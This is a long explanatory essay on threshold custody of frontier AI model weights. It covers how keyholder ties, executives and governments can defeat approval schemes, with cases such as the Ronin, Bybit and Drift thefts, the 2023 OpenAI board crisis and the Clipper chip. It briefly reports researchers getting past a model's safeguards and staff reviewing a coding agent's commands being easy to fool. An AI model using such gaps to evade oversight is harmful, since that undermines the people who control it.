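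RAND adapted its controls from a general catalogue by NIST, the US standards agency. The catalogue includes dual authorization, which requires two authorized people to approve an action, and NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. Rotation would help against an engineer who always asks the same friend, but not against a chief executive if everyone in the rotation reports to that executive.

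The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is designed to defend against the most capable states, relies partly on physical separation. It bans direct network links between isolated zones at different sites, which would hinder an executive with a laptop as much as a foreign spy. But separation alone doesn't determine who may give orders to the people working inside a zone.

### Two approvers with the same boss

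Picking approvers at random is an easy way to reduce the risk of collusion. Suppose the example lab lets twenty employees request or approve copies of the weights, and 5 percent of such people would help a thief. If the system picks the approver at random, a rogue engineer has a 5 percent chance of getting a dishonest one. If the engineer can choose among the other nineteen, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62 percent, although the engineer still has to find that person.

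Honest approvers may also stop paying attention. In February Anthropic reported that even simple attempts to make a bad command look relevant could probably fool staff reviewing its coding agent's commands. It suspected that staff had grown less careful because almost every command was harmless. Requests for weights are rarer and more serious, so approvers probably read them more closely, but the example lab should still test its approvers with occasional fake requests.

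A chief executive can misuse two-person approval even when the approver is honest and careful. The executive can tell one engineer to request the weights for an urgent security test and tell another to approve the request. Both may believe the explanation, and the log will show a correctly approved request.

| Control | Thief with one stolen account | Rogue engineer | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
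| Second approval | Must also deceive or hack an approver | Needs an accomplice or a careless approver | Can instruct both employees |
| Limit on outgoing data | Needs much longer and may be noticed | Needs much longer and may be noticed | Can order an exception |
| Approved software | Can't run unknown programs on staff computers | Has to work with approved programs | Can order an addition to the list |
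| Central logs | Leaves traces | Leaves traces | Leaves traces, but may control who reads them |

Two-party authorization still offers some protection against a leader, because at least two other people must take part and either can refuse or report the request. In its policy, Anthropic gives staff an anonymous way to report possible violations and promises to protect them from retaliation. But an employee who refuses an order from the chief executive risks their career over what may be a legitimate request, and has little time or information to make the decision.

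The example lab could keep its existing approval system and require the second approval to come from its outside auditor. The chief executive could then no longer get a request approved by instructing two employees. The auditor would need staff who understood the requests and could answer them at night. It would also need enough other clients that it could refuse a request without fearing for its business.

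## Choosing keyholders who are independent

A three-of-five threshold protects the example lab only if an attacker who wins over one keyholder is no closer to winning over the others. If three of the five share an employer, an approval app or a trusted friend, the attacker may need to succeed only once.

### The arithmetic of a shared boss

Suppose each of n keyholders has the same chance p of falling to an attacker, whether through bribery, hacking, threats or deception. If they fall independently of one another, the chance that at least k of them fall, which is enough to open the lock, is

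P = the sum of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for every i from k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keyholders out of n. With five keyholders, a threshold of three and a 5 percent chance each, the sum has three terms:

- Exactly three fall: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.001128
- Exactly four fall: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.000030
- All five fall: 0.05⁵ = 0.0000003

The total is about 0.12 percent, or one in 860. Now suppose three of the five keyholders report to one person and would follow that person's orders, and that person has a 5 percent chance of being compromised. The chance that three or more keyholders are compromised is then at least 5 percent, about forty times higher, even though the rule still requires three of five.

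A much weaker connection between keyholders also raises the risk. If all five keyholders use the same approval app and there is a 1 percent chance that somebody tampers with it, the total risk rises from 0.12 to 1.11 percent. Halving each keyholder's own risk, perhaps with better training and safer devices, would only lower the total to 1.01 percent, so the lab would do better to replace the shared app.

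The same formula applies when a chief executive already controls some of the keyholders. The table assumes that each of the others has a 5 percent chance of giving in.

| Keyholders the chief executive already controls | Chance of reaching three |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12% |
| One | 1.4% |
| Two | 14% |
| Three | 100% |

The 5 percent figure is illustrative, since nobody has good data on how often keyholders of this kind are compromised. The comparisons are more useful than the absolute figures.

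### Nine validators, one company

Thieves exploited this weakness in March 2022, when they robbed the Ronin bridge. The bridge held cryptocurrency that players of the game *Axie Infinity* had moved from Ethereum to Ronin, a smaller blockchain built for the game. Nine computers called validators could approve withdrawals, and each withdrawal needed signatures from five of them.

Sky Mavis, the company that makes the game, ran four of the nine validators. According to two unnamed sources in The Block's *How a fake job offer took down the world’s most popular crypto* (2022), people posing as recruiters approached its staff on LinkedIn. After several rounds of interviews, a senior engineer opened a PDF containing a generous job offer, which let spyware into the company's systems. From there the thieves reached all four validators.

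The thieves still needed a fifth signature. Ronin's *Back to Building* traces it to November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge in users and asked for help from the Axie DAO, a group that supported the game and ran its own validator. The group authorised Sky Mavis to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Three months later the thieves used a Sky Mavis server to obtain the group's signature.

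On 23 March the attackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, in two withdrawals. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large outflows and didn't notice the theft for six days, until a user complained that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI put the theft at $620 million and blamed hackers linked to North Korea, as UPI (2022) reported.

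If the nine validators had been independent, each with a 5 percent chance of being compromised, thieves would have compromised at least five about once in 30,000 attempts. But breaking into Sky Mavis was enough to produce five signatures, so the actual chance of theft was the chance that someone could break into that one company.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) is only partly right to name the small number of validators as the root cause, because a hundred validators would have been no safer if Sky Mavis had run most of them. The company raised the threshold from five signatures to eight, which would have left the thieves three short. It had chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. With a threshold of eight, two such failures would halt withdrawals.

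The unrevoked permission is the detail most relevant to a lab. A keyholder going on holiday might let the head of security approve routine requests for two weeks, and the list of five keyholders would not show the change. Any such delegation should expire automatically, and the other keyholders should know about it.

### Ties between keyholders

Seven kinds of tie can turn several keyholders into one:

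- Employer: people in the same organisation take orders from the same management.
- Pay: whoever pays the keyholders' fees can threaten to stop.
- Power of dismissal: somebody who can remove keyholders may not need to persuade them.
- Shareholding: people who own part of the lab all lose money if a refusal delays a product.
- Jurisdiction: one law or court order can bind every keyholder in a country.
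- Shared devices or software: a single hack can reach several keyholders or deceive them all.
- Friendship: a trusted acquaintance can lead several people into the same mistake.

Attackers stole $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025 by deceiving its signers through software they all shared. Several employees had to approve each large transfer, and all of them did so through Safe{Wallet}, an outside platform. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts how the attackers broke into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the page that the signers saw. The page displayed a routine transfer while the signers' devices received a different transaction, and the signers approved it without checking the full details on their devices. More signers would not have helped if they had all trusted the same page.

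Thieves relied more on friendship when they stole about $285 million from Drift, another exchange, in April 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) describes how they posed as a trading firm from the autumn of 2025. They met Drift's staff at conferences, joined working sessions and deposited over $1 million of their own money. Drift had a five-member security council, any two of whom could approve a change. The thieves got two members to sign transactions in advance, and neither member realised that these would hand over control of the platform. A threshold of two was already weak. If each member independently has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, at least two of the five will be compromised about 2.3 percent of the time, twenty times as often as at least three. The two signers were also not compromised independently, because the same thieves had been winning the trust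 of the whole organisation.

A lab can test its list of keyholders by asking, for each kind of tie between them, whether one order, payment, hack or lie could compromise two of them at once. It should then count the fewest separate successes an attacker would need to get a quorum. At Ronin, an attacker nominally needed five but actually needed only one.

The test could turn up a problem with the example lab's five keyholders, even though their titles sound independent. Suppose the trustees appoint the independent director, and that director's board hires the auditor. Somebody who gained control of the trustees could eventually choose a friendly director and help choose a friendly auditor. Together with the trustees, they would make a quorum, and neither the head of security nor the public body would have had any say. The lab could prevent this by having somebody other than the board select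 the auditor.

### Who could hold a share

No candidate is free of every tie. The best a lab can do is to pick people whose ties lead to different places.

| Candidate | Main ties | Other drawback | Reasonable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Employer, pay, dismissal and usually shares | Will rarely defy the chief executive | One seat, for technical knowledge |
| Independent director | Board fees, sometimes shares or friendship with management | Part-time, and relies on management for information | One seat |
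| Trustee | Whoever appoints and pays the trustees | May have no technical staff | One seat, if the trust has its own money |
| Employees' representative | Employer, pay and often shares | Exposed to pressure from colleagues | A seat only with strong job protection |
| Auditor | Fees from the lab | May want to keep the client | One seat, on a fixed contract |
| Officer appointed by a court | The court's jurisdiction | Slow, and unlikely to know the technology | Disputes and emergencies |
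| Rival company | Often the same investors or cloud supplier | Gains if the lab is delayed | At most one seat |
| University | Donations, computing credits, former students at the lab | Security often weaker than a company's | One seat, with help on security |

The employees' representative is the keyholder whose independence is hardest to judge. Employees see more than outsiders do, and a representative elected by the staff does not owe the seat to the chief executive. But the chief executive still controls the representative's career, and a representative who owns shares gets richer from any approval that helps the company. A lab that gives the staff a seat should let only the staff remove their representative, and should guarantee the representative's salary for some time after the term ends.

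An auditor's independence depends largely on how the lab pays its fee. If the lab pays monthly, it can punish a refusal immediately by stopping payment. The lab could instead deposit three years' fees with a third party at the start, with no power to withdraw them. The auditor might still hope for a renewal, so a single long term would be safer than several short ones.

A rival has the opposite problem, since it would readily refuse the chief executive but might refuse everyone else too. It has a motive to steal the model, but its one share would not help. The larger worry is that a request to unlock a checkpoint could reveal when the lab plans to release its next model. Rivals would therefore be better at approving rare acts, such as replacing the wrapping key, than daily work.

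A judge controls a court officer's orders and fees, which makes the officer hard for the lab's chief executive to influence. But courts act on cases that somebody brings to them, so an officer is more useful for deciding whether the lab may delete a disputed checkpoint than for routine approvals, such as for a new serving program. Governments are independent in a different way, but they also have much greater power to misuse a key.

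### Five days at OpenAI

The ties in the table matter most when a refusal would have serious consequences. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had clear formal power over their chief executive, but they lost most of it within five days of using it.

A nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI at the time. On Friday 17 November, four of the board's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. The four were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

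Toner later testified that the board acted because of a pattern in Altman's behaviour, including his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Altman denied at the same trial that he was dishonest. Toner also told the jury that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). If so, the directors could dismiss the chief executive but depended on him to tell them what the company was doing.

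By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The threat was credible because Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI and, according to the letter quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, had promised every employee a job.

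The staff also had money at stake. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that they had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and that the dismissal put the deal in doubt. Nearly all of them signed, though many probably did so because they trusted Altman or feared for their work, rather than for the money. Whatever their motives, a keyholder elected by that staff would have found it very hard to side with the board.

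Sutskever signed the letter himself and testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner held out despite legal pressure. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports her account that a company lawyer told her she would breach her legal duties to OpenAI if she didn't resign immediately, because Altman's dismissal might bring the company down. She answered that even this could be consistent with the nonprofit's mission. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

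The law firm WilmerHale reviewed these events for a committee of the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the review found that the old board had acted within its authority and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the old board had acted hastily, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that it had not expected to destabilise the company.

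People still disagree about whether the directors were right. The case matters for shared custody because a stake in the company's survival was itself a tie. Sutskever had a job, colleagues and a life's work at OpenAI, and within three days he had concluded, without being bribed or hacked, that holding out would wreck it. Every keyholder who would suffer from the lab's collapse is open to the same argument at the same moment, and the formula's assumption of independence then fails.

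Keyholders have an advantage over the OpenAI directors because they can refuse to unlock a file by doing nothing, whereas the directors' dismissal needed the cooperation of staff who would not give it. Pressure from 747 signatories cannot replace a missing key share, but it can make a keyholder want to give in. Under a three-of-five rule, keeping the file locked takes three refusals, because if only two keyholders refuse, the other three can open it. The example lab therefore needs three keyholders who could accept its failure. The public body qualifies, and so does the auditor if the lab is a small client. The trustee qualifies only if the trust has its own money and its members accept, as Toner did, that serving the mission might sometimes mean the end of the company.

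### What a keyholder needs

Even an independent keyholder can approve a harmful request, usually by misunderstanding it. Anyone making a request at the example lab should therefore give more detail than "urgent security test". They should state the checkpoint's fingerprint and whether they want to copy, run, alter or delete the model. They should also state which machines will receive the data key, who will have access and for how long, and what could leave those machines.

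The keyholder also has to see the real request. The head of security might use the lab's own approval app, while the auditor and the public body decode the signed request with software from other suppliers. If their screens show different requests, they stop and call one another. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* suggests similar checks for cryptocurrency firms, including simulating a transaction before anyone signs and reading its raw data instead of relying on the interface.

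Few trustees could tell whether a new version of the serving program had a hidden way to export weights, so keyholders need expert help. But if all five rely on the same consultant, that consultant in effect controls the quorum. The lab should pay for at least two review teams that work separately, and let the outside keyholders choose one of the teams.

Haste makes these problems worse. Crowell & Moring recommend a delay of 24 to 72 hours between approving an important action and carrying it out, so that a security team can still stop it. Drift had no such delay, and the thieves drained it within minutes. The example lab can wait, because its servers restart automatically under a release policy and its keyholders decide mainly on changes to that policy. It would need a faster procedure for urgent repairs, but an executive in a hurry would be tempted to call everything urgent, so the lab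 could limit fast approval to programs the keyholders had already reviewed. Approvals should also lapse after a few days. The thieves collected signatures from Drift's council using a feature that kept them valid indefinitely, whereas an ordinary transaction on that network expires after about 90 seconds.

Finally, a keyholder needs protection from reprisal. Toner's account suggests what to put in writing beforehand. The custody agreement should state that a keyholder may refuse even if the refusal harms the company, cover legal costs for decisions made in good faith, and pay for a lawyer who does not also work for the lab. The keyholder's fee should be the same whether the keyholder approves or refuses a request. Anyone who dismisses a keyholder should have to give a reason, and the dismissal should not take effect while a request is pending. These terms would not have spared the OpenAI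 directors their staff's anger, but they would have made the lawyer's warning easier to ignore.

### Do more outsiders give thieves more targets?

A security team might object that every outside keyholder is another person a spy could bribe and another office a spy could burgle. The RAND researchers wanted fewer people to have access to the weights, and shared custody adds outsiders to that group.

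The objection is correct if the lab adds keyholders without raising the threshold. With a 5 percent chance each, and assuming independence:

| Rule | Chance that thieves reach a quorum |
|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.12% |
| Three of seven | 0.38% |
| Three of nine | 0.84% |
| Four of seven | 0.019% |
| Five of nine | 0.0033% |

Requiring approval from any three of nine keyholders, instead of any three of five, makes theft seven times as likely. Requiring five of nine makes theft about 35 times less likely than requiring three of five, but the lab then has to gather five approvals every time.

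The objection also has force if the outsiders are careless. Suppose the example lab's three outside keyholders (the trustee, the auditor and the public body) each have a 15 percent chance of being compromised, while the other two stay at 5 percent. The thieves' chance of success rises from 0.12 to about 0.98 percent. Replacing the outsiders with employees who also have a 5 percent chance each would not necessarily be safer, because five employees would probably share an office, a login system and an IT department. With only a 1 percent chance that somebody compromises all of them together, the all-employee lock fails 1.11 percent of the time, slightly more often than the lock with careless outsiders.

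The difference is much larger against the chief executive. A chief executive who could order five employees to approve would certainly succeed. With the three careless outsiders, a chief executive who controlled only the head of security would have about a 7.7 percent chance. If the independent director also gave in, the chance would rise to 39 percent, because approval from any one of the three outsiders would then be enough. Under the alternative rule of one approval from the company and two from outside, that chance would be 6 percent. A lab that doubts its outsiders' security can therefore help them improve it, or require two of them to agree, without returning control to its own staff.

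Outside keyholders do not need a copy of the model. If each holds only a key share, thieves who collect three shares must still steal the encrypted weights from the lab. Under the dispersal scheme, each keyholder also stores a fragment of the encrypted file, so any three keyholders together have both the key and the file, and thieves who rob them do not need to break into the lab. A lab that chooses dispersal to stop its leaders from deleting evidence should require stronger security from its outside keyholders than a lab that gives them only shares.

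## Governments and regulators as keyholders

One of the example lab's five keyholders is a public body, such as a regulator. Unlike the other four, it belongs to a state, which can also seize computers and order people to hand over keys. Its power over the model depends on whether it holds a share that can only block access to the weights, a share that helps unlock them, or a copy of the weights themselves.

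### A veto, a working share and a full copy

Under a plain three-of-five scheme, the public body holds one share and can unlock the model with any two other keyholders. It can't block an unlocking alone, because the other four can still supply three approvals. To keep the model locked, it would have to persuade two of them to refuse as well.

The lab could instead give the public body a veto share. In the earlier example, where the secret was 11, the dealer would choose 4 at random, give it to the public body, and split the remaining 7 among the other four keyholders with a threshold of three. Nobody could then unlock the model without the public body, but the public body would need three of the other keyholders instead of two to unlock it.

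A government that holds a full copy has a readable set of the weights on its own machines. It can run them, retrain them or pass them on without asking anyone, but the copy gives it no power to stop the lab from using the original.

| What the public body holds | Can it block the lab alone? | Can it use the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Veto share | Yes | Only with three of the other four keyholders |
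| Working share | No, it needs two more refusals | With any two other keyholders |
| Full copy | No | Yes, alone |

Giving the public body a veto share protects much better against the lab's leadership. Suppose a chief executive controls the head of security and the independent director, and each of the other keyholders has a 5 percent chance of giving in. Under plain three of five, the chief executive has a 14 percent chance of reaching a quorum. With the veto share, the chief executive needs both the public body and either the trustee or the auditor, and the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. However, the public body could then stop all work on the model, and losing its share would lock the weights permanently.

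A working share is also more useful to a state than to a private keyholder, because a quorum still needs the encrypted file to recover the weights. A government might obtain that file with a warrant, while a dishonest auditor would have to steal it from the lab.

### The Clipper chip

The United States tried splitting keys between public bodies in the 1990s. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed for telephones. The chip would encrypt calls strongly but let police listen in when they had legal authority.

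Each chip had a permanent 80-bit key. The government kept a copy of that key in two parts, one at NIST and the other at a division of the Treasury Department. Either part alone revealed nothing, so this was a two-of-two scheme. A wiretap worked as follows:

1. The two phones agreed on a temporary key for the call.
2. The caller's chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the temporary key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key, along with the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum. The chip encrypted the whole block with a key common to all Clipper chips.
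3. Police who had tapped the line used the common key to read the serial number.
4. They showed their legal authority to both agencies, received the two parts and combined them. With the permanent key they could recover the temporary key and listen to the call.

The receiving chip refused to decrypt the call if the checksum was wrong. This was meant to stop callers from leaving out the access field.

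Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that the 16-bit checksum was too weak. It has only 65,536 possible values, so a block of random data passes about once in 65,536 tries. The prototype computer card he used ran the same system and took about 38 milliseconds to test a block, so he could expect to spend about 42 minutes finding a false block that passed. The receiving device would accept that block, but police would recover nothing useful from it. The delay was too long for starting a phone call but tolerable for email.

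The Clipper chip was unpopular before Blaze published. Privacy groups objected to the government holding keys, the cipher was classified, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that US agencies could tap. AT&T sold few of its Clipper phones, and by 1996 the scheme was effectively defunct.

Blaze could bypass the escrow without the escrowed keys because the user had the device and could feed it false data. A lab's leadership is in a similar position, since it controls the training machines. If an executive has staff save an unencrypted checkpoint, the public body cannot block use of that copy by withholding its key share.

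The choice of agencies was also a weakness, because Commerce, which oversees NIST, and Treasury both answer to the president. Splitting the key protected callers from a corrupt official in one agency, but not from an administration that gave orders to both. The agencies also released a chip's permanent key, which could decrypt every call made with that chip, not only those covered by a warrant. Threshold decryption would avoid the equivalent problem at the lab.

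### Does the case against government keys apply to models?

By 2015, senior officials in the United States and Britain were again asking for a way to read encrypted messages. Fifteen security researchers, including Blaze, argued against this in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They wrote about the communications of millions of people, and some of their arguments apply better than others to a few model keys.

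Modern messaging programs delete their temporary keys after use, so a thief who breaks in today can't read last month's messages. One argument against government access to messages was that somebody would have to store those keys or an equivalent. The argument doesn't apply to a model, because a lab has to keep the data key for as long as it wants to use the weights.

Abelson and his co-authors also warned that access systems add complexity, which creates security holes. In one of their examples, intruders switched on the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about a hundred people, including senior members of the government. A model lock involves far fewer products and keys, so reviewers have a realistic chance of examining all of it. But if the lab built a special route for the public body to inspect weights, an intruder might use it too.

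Their argument about concentrated targets is harder to dismiss. Whoever stole a government's master key could read everything the government could, and hackers had recently taken the personnel records of millions of people from a US agency. The researchers noted that security engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several keyholders, but thought this impractical for police, who wanted rapid access. The example lab's keyholders meet only every few weeks to approve changes, so the lab can take these precautions.

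The damage from a theft depends on what the public body holds. A thief who takes the veto share removes one possible refusal. A thief who takes a working share still needs two more, while one who takes a full copy has the model. The argument about concentrated targets therefore applies mainly to giving the public body a full copy.

Deciding which governments should have access is almost the same problem for model weights as for messaging services. If one state gets a share, others where the lab does business may demand one too. A messaging company could at least try to limit each government's access to users in its own territory, but a lab can't divide a model by territory because every working share helps to unlock the whole model.

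### Nine countries and one model

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes giving the shares to several governments from the start. His plan is for a joint project to build AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

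Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that, if technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and distribute parts to each founding member. Decryption would need the agreement of two-thirds of the members, or six of nine. The aim is to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once the project has built AGI. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing scheme or something similar.

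The plan distributes votes and key shares differently. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members. Everyone else would have at most 48 percent of the votes, so the United States could block any major decision. For decryption, however, each founding member counts once, so six of the other eight could decrypt the weights over American objections. This would violate the project's voting rules, but the cryptography would not prevent it. American negotiators would probably ask for a veto share.

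If each member has the same illustrative 5 percent chance of being compromised, and those chances are independent, a thief would compromise six of the nine about once in 870,000 attempts. The real risk is higher because five of the nine are Five Eyes countries, which already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. A lie or a spy that worked on one of them might therefore compromise all five, leaving the thief one member short of a quorum.

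Splitting the key also does little to protect the weights once the model is running, because they must be readable in the data centres' memory, and half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. MacAskill therefore adds kill switches and gives the leaders of all nine founding members access to them. If any one leader could use the switches alone, and each member had an independent 5 percent chance of misusing them or losing control of them, the chance of this happening with at least one member would be about 37 percent (1 − 0.95⁹). The host country might also disconnect the switches in its data centres before seizing the centres.

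MacAskill himself doubts that the United States would accept the kill switches. He describes a milder version that Lukas Finnveden suggested, in which each member owns some of the processors and can destroy only its own. Destroying them would reduce the project's computing power, but a country that had already copied the weights would keep its copy and its own processors.

He also worries that decisions would be slow, that secrets would be harder to keep among more participants, and that the founding group would exclude most of the world's population. He expects many of the details to be wrong, and has become more hesitant about the whole idea since writing the plan. The six-of-nine rule is still a useful model for custody, because it is meant to restrain the participant that has the most power and owns much of the hardware.

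### Stopping a model without a share

In June 2026 the US government took a frontier model out of service without holding any part of its key. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

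The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small because several weaker models could find the same flaws. This is the company's account of its own product, though the company also says government testers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

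On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter to block the technique. It also promised to give the government more early access to some future models, and computing power for testing and research.

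The directive's legal basis is uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but Anthropic complied at once, so it took effect before a court could rule on it.

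This was a veto over use, in one respect stronger than the public body's working share, because the government didn't need two other keyholders to agree. But it depended on Anthropic's obedience, because Anthropic still had the weights and such an order would not physically prevent a dishonest chief executive from running a model in secret. The government also had to know about the problem before it could act, and in this case it learned of it from another company's research. A keyholder, by contrast, would receive a request before anyone could unlock the model, and a missing share would keep the model locked whether or not the chief executive obeyed the law.

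The state can therefore close a public service without a key share, but it might need one to learn about and refuse something the company is trying to hide.

### Ordering the other keyholders

A state that wants to unlock the weights may be able to compel the other keyholders to help. At the example lab, a government that controlled the public body would need only two more shares. If all the keyholders were in its territory, it could try to order the head of security and the auditor to approve.

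In Britain, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 allows the authorities to require somebody to disclose a decryption key. Refusal can lead to two years in prison, or five in a national security case.

The US Defense Production Act works less directly. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes that it lets the government control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. She thinks these powers might let the government bring AI development into a single public project without formally nationalising the companies. But using the Act on that scale is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. It is even less certain that the Act could force an individual trustee to approve a decryption request.

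Unlike bribery, compulsion can work on honest people. An auditor who would never take money may obey a court order, and may even have a duty to. Independence tests for keyholders therefore need to count everyone one government could order to act. The custody agreement should require keyholders to take their own legal advice and, where the law allows, to tell the others about any order they receive. This could give somebody time to challenge an invalid order, though it wouldn't defeat a valid one.

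### The copy at Los Alamos

A government can also obtain the weights by agreement. In January 2025 OpenAI and the US government announced a deal to put one of the company's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory (Axios, *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, 2025). Los Alamos is one of the three main US nuclear weapons laboratories.

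Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that OpenAI representatives arrived that May with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model. By the end of August, Venado was running o3 on a classified network for researchers at all three laboratories, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The planned work included studying how plutonium ages.

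OpenAI said its security-cleared researchers would help review uses of its models. This may give the company real influence, but it is different from holding a key. Neither the laboratory's announcement nor the Vox story mentions any technical control that OpenAI kept over the copy.

Suppose the example lab made a similar delivery. Three of its five keyholders would have to approve the release. Once the government had loaded the readable weights onto its own machines, the keyholders could no longer control that copy. Even if they changed the wrapping key, dismissed the chief executive or destroyed every file at the lab, the government could still run the model.

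The lab could try to keep some control by delivering encrypted weights and using attested release with regular renewals. On an isolated network, somebody would have to carry the renewals in by hand. But the government would own the building and the processors, and the cheap hardware attacks of 2025 and 2026 show that an owner with physical access may be able to defeat these protections. The keyholders should therefore approve such a delivery only if they would accept the government having the model permanently.

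Those delivering a model to a government should also ask who inside the government will control it. The delivery could help a head of state gain exclusive access to a powerful model. Sending an older or less capable model, or one trained for a narrow task, would limit the harm.

### Dividing the public share

The lab could reduce the power of any one government office by splitting the public body's share again. An executive agency, a court-appointed officer and an officer chosen by the legislature could each hold a piece, with any two needed to use the share. A president who controlled only the agency would then control none of the five shares. Drafting the law could be difficult, since US constitutional law limits the executive tasks that officers under Congress's control can perform. A court or legislature would also take longer to respond, so this arrangement suits rare decisions, such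 as whether to deliver a full copy.

Dividing public shares among countries protects better against compulsion, because an order in one country may have no force in another. With a three-of-five rule, however, the lab can't balance two countries. One of them will always contain at least three keyholders and therefore a possible quorum. The lab has three simple ways to prevent this:

- Spread five keyholders over three countries, with two, two and one.
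- Use four keyholders, two in each of two countries, with a threshold of three.
- Use six keyholders, three in each of two countries, with a threshold of four.

No single government could then open the lock by ordering every keyholder in its territory to cooperate. In the last two arrangements, either government could keep it closed. With keyholders split two, two and one among three countries, those from any two countries could open it together, because only three keyholders need to agree. The two countries with two keyholders each could open it even if one of the four refused.

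A government might also forbid foreign keyholders to act if it treated taking part in custody as access to the model. The June directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees even when they worked in the United States. Under the two-two-one arrangement, an order forbidding foreign keyholders to act could remove three of the five and leave two, one short of a quorum.

The location of the example lab's servers also matters, because a government that seized them while they were running might read the weights from memory without any shares. If the servers had to renew their permission every 24 hours through brokers in all three countries, three keyholders could refuse renewal after a seizure. The government would still have up to a day to attack the hardware or copy its memory.

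## Who can change the locks

Any three of the example lab's keyholders can unlock its model, but someone who can replace the keyholders doesn't need to persuade them. Every custody system has this second, less visible means of access, which is the power to change the keyholders, the threshold, the HSM firmware and the release policy that determines which servers may receive a data key. A thief or chief executive who controls these changes can follow every rule for unlocking the model and still get the weights.

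### Six occasions for a change

Somebody will have to set or change a rule for the lab's wrapping key at least six times. The people listed in the second column make each decision unless the custody agreement assigns it to somebody else.

| Occasion | Who decides by default | What the power would let them do |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the key | The engineers who set up the HSM | Keep a second copy, or choose a looser rule |
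| Backing it up | The team that runs storage | Restore the key to a device with rules of their own |
| Staff turnover | Whoever appoints the keyholder, and the administrator who registers the new card | Fill a quorum with allies |
| New hardware | The data centre team | Add a doctored machine to the approved list |
| New serving code | The engineers who maintain the program | Win approval for a version that exports weights or keeps no records |
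| Emergency repair | The engineer on call | Skip the usual approvals, and leave the shortcut in place |

Nearly all of these people work for the chief executive. Changing the locks is also more useful to an attacker than a single unlocking, because three approvals for a bad serving program release the data key at every restart, without anyone asking the keyholders again, rather than just once.

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (keeping a secret) from integrity (preventing unauthorized changes). In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that AI companies and governments have neglected integrity, and that nobody has yet produced an equivalent of RAND's security levels for it. In a custody system, a failure of integrity soon leads to a failure of confidentiality, because an attacker who can rewrite the rules can have the key released.

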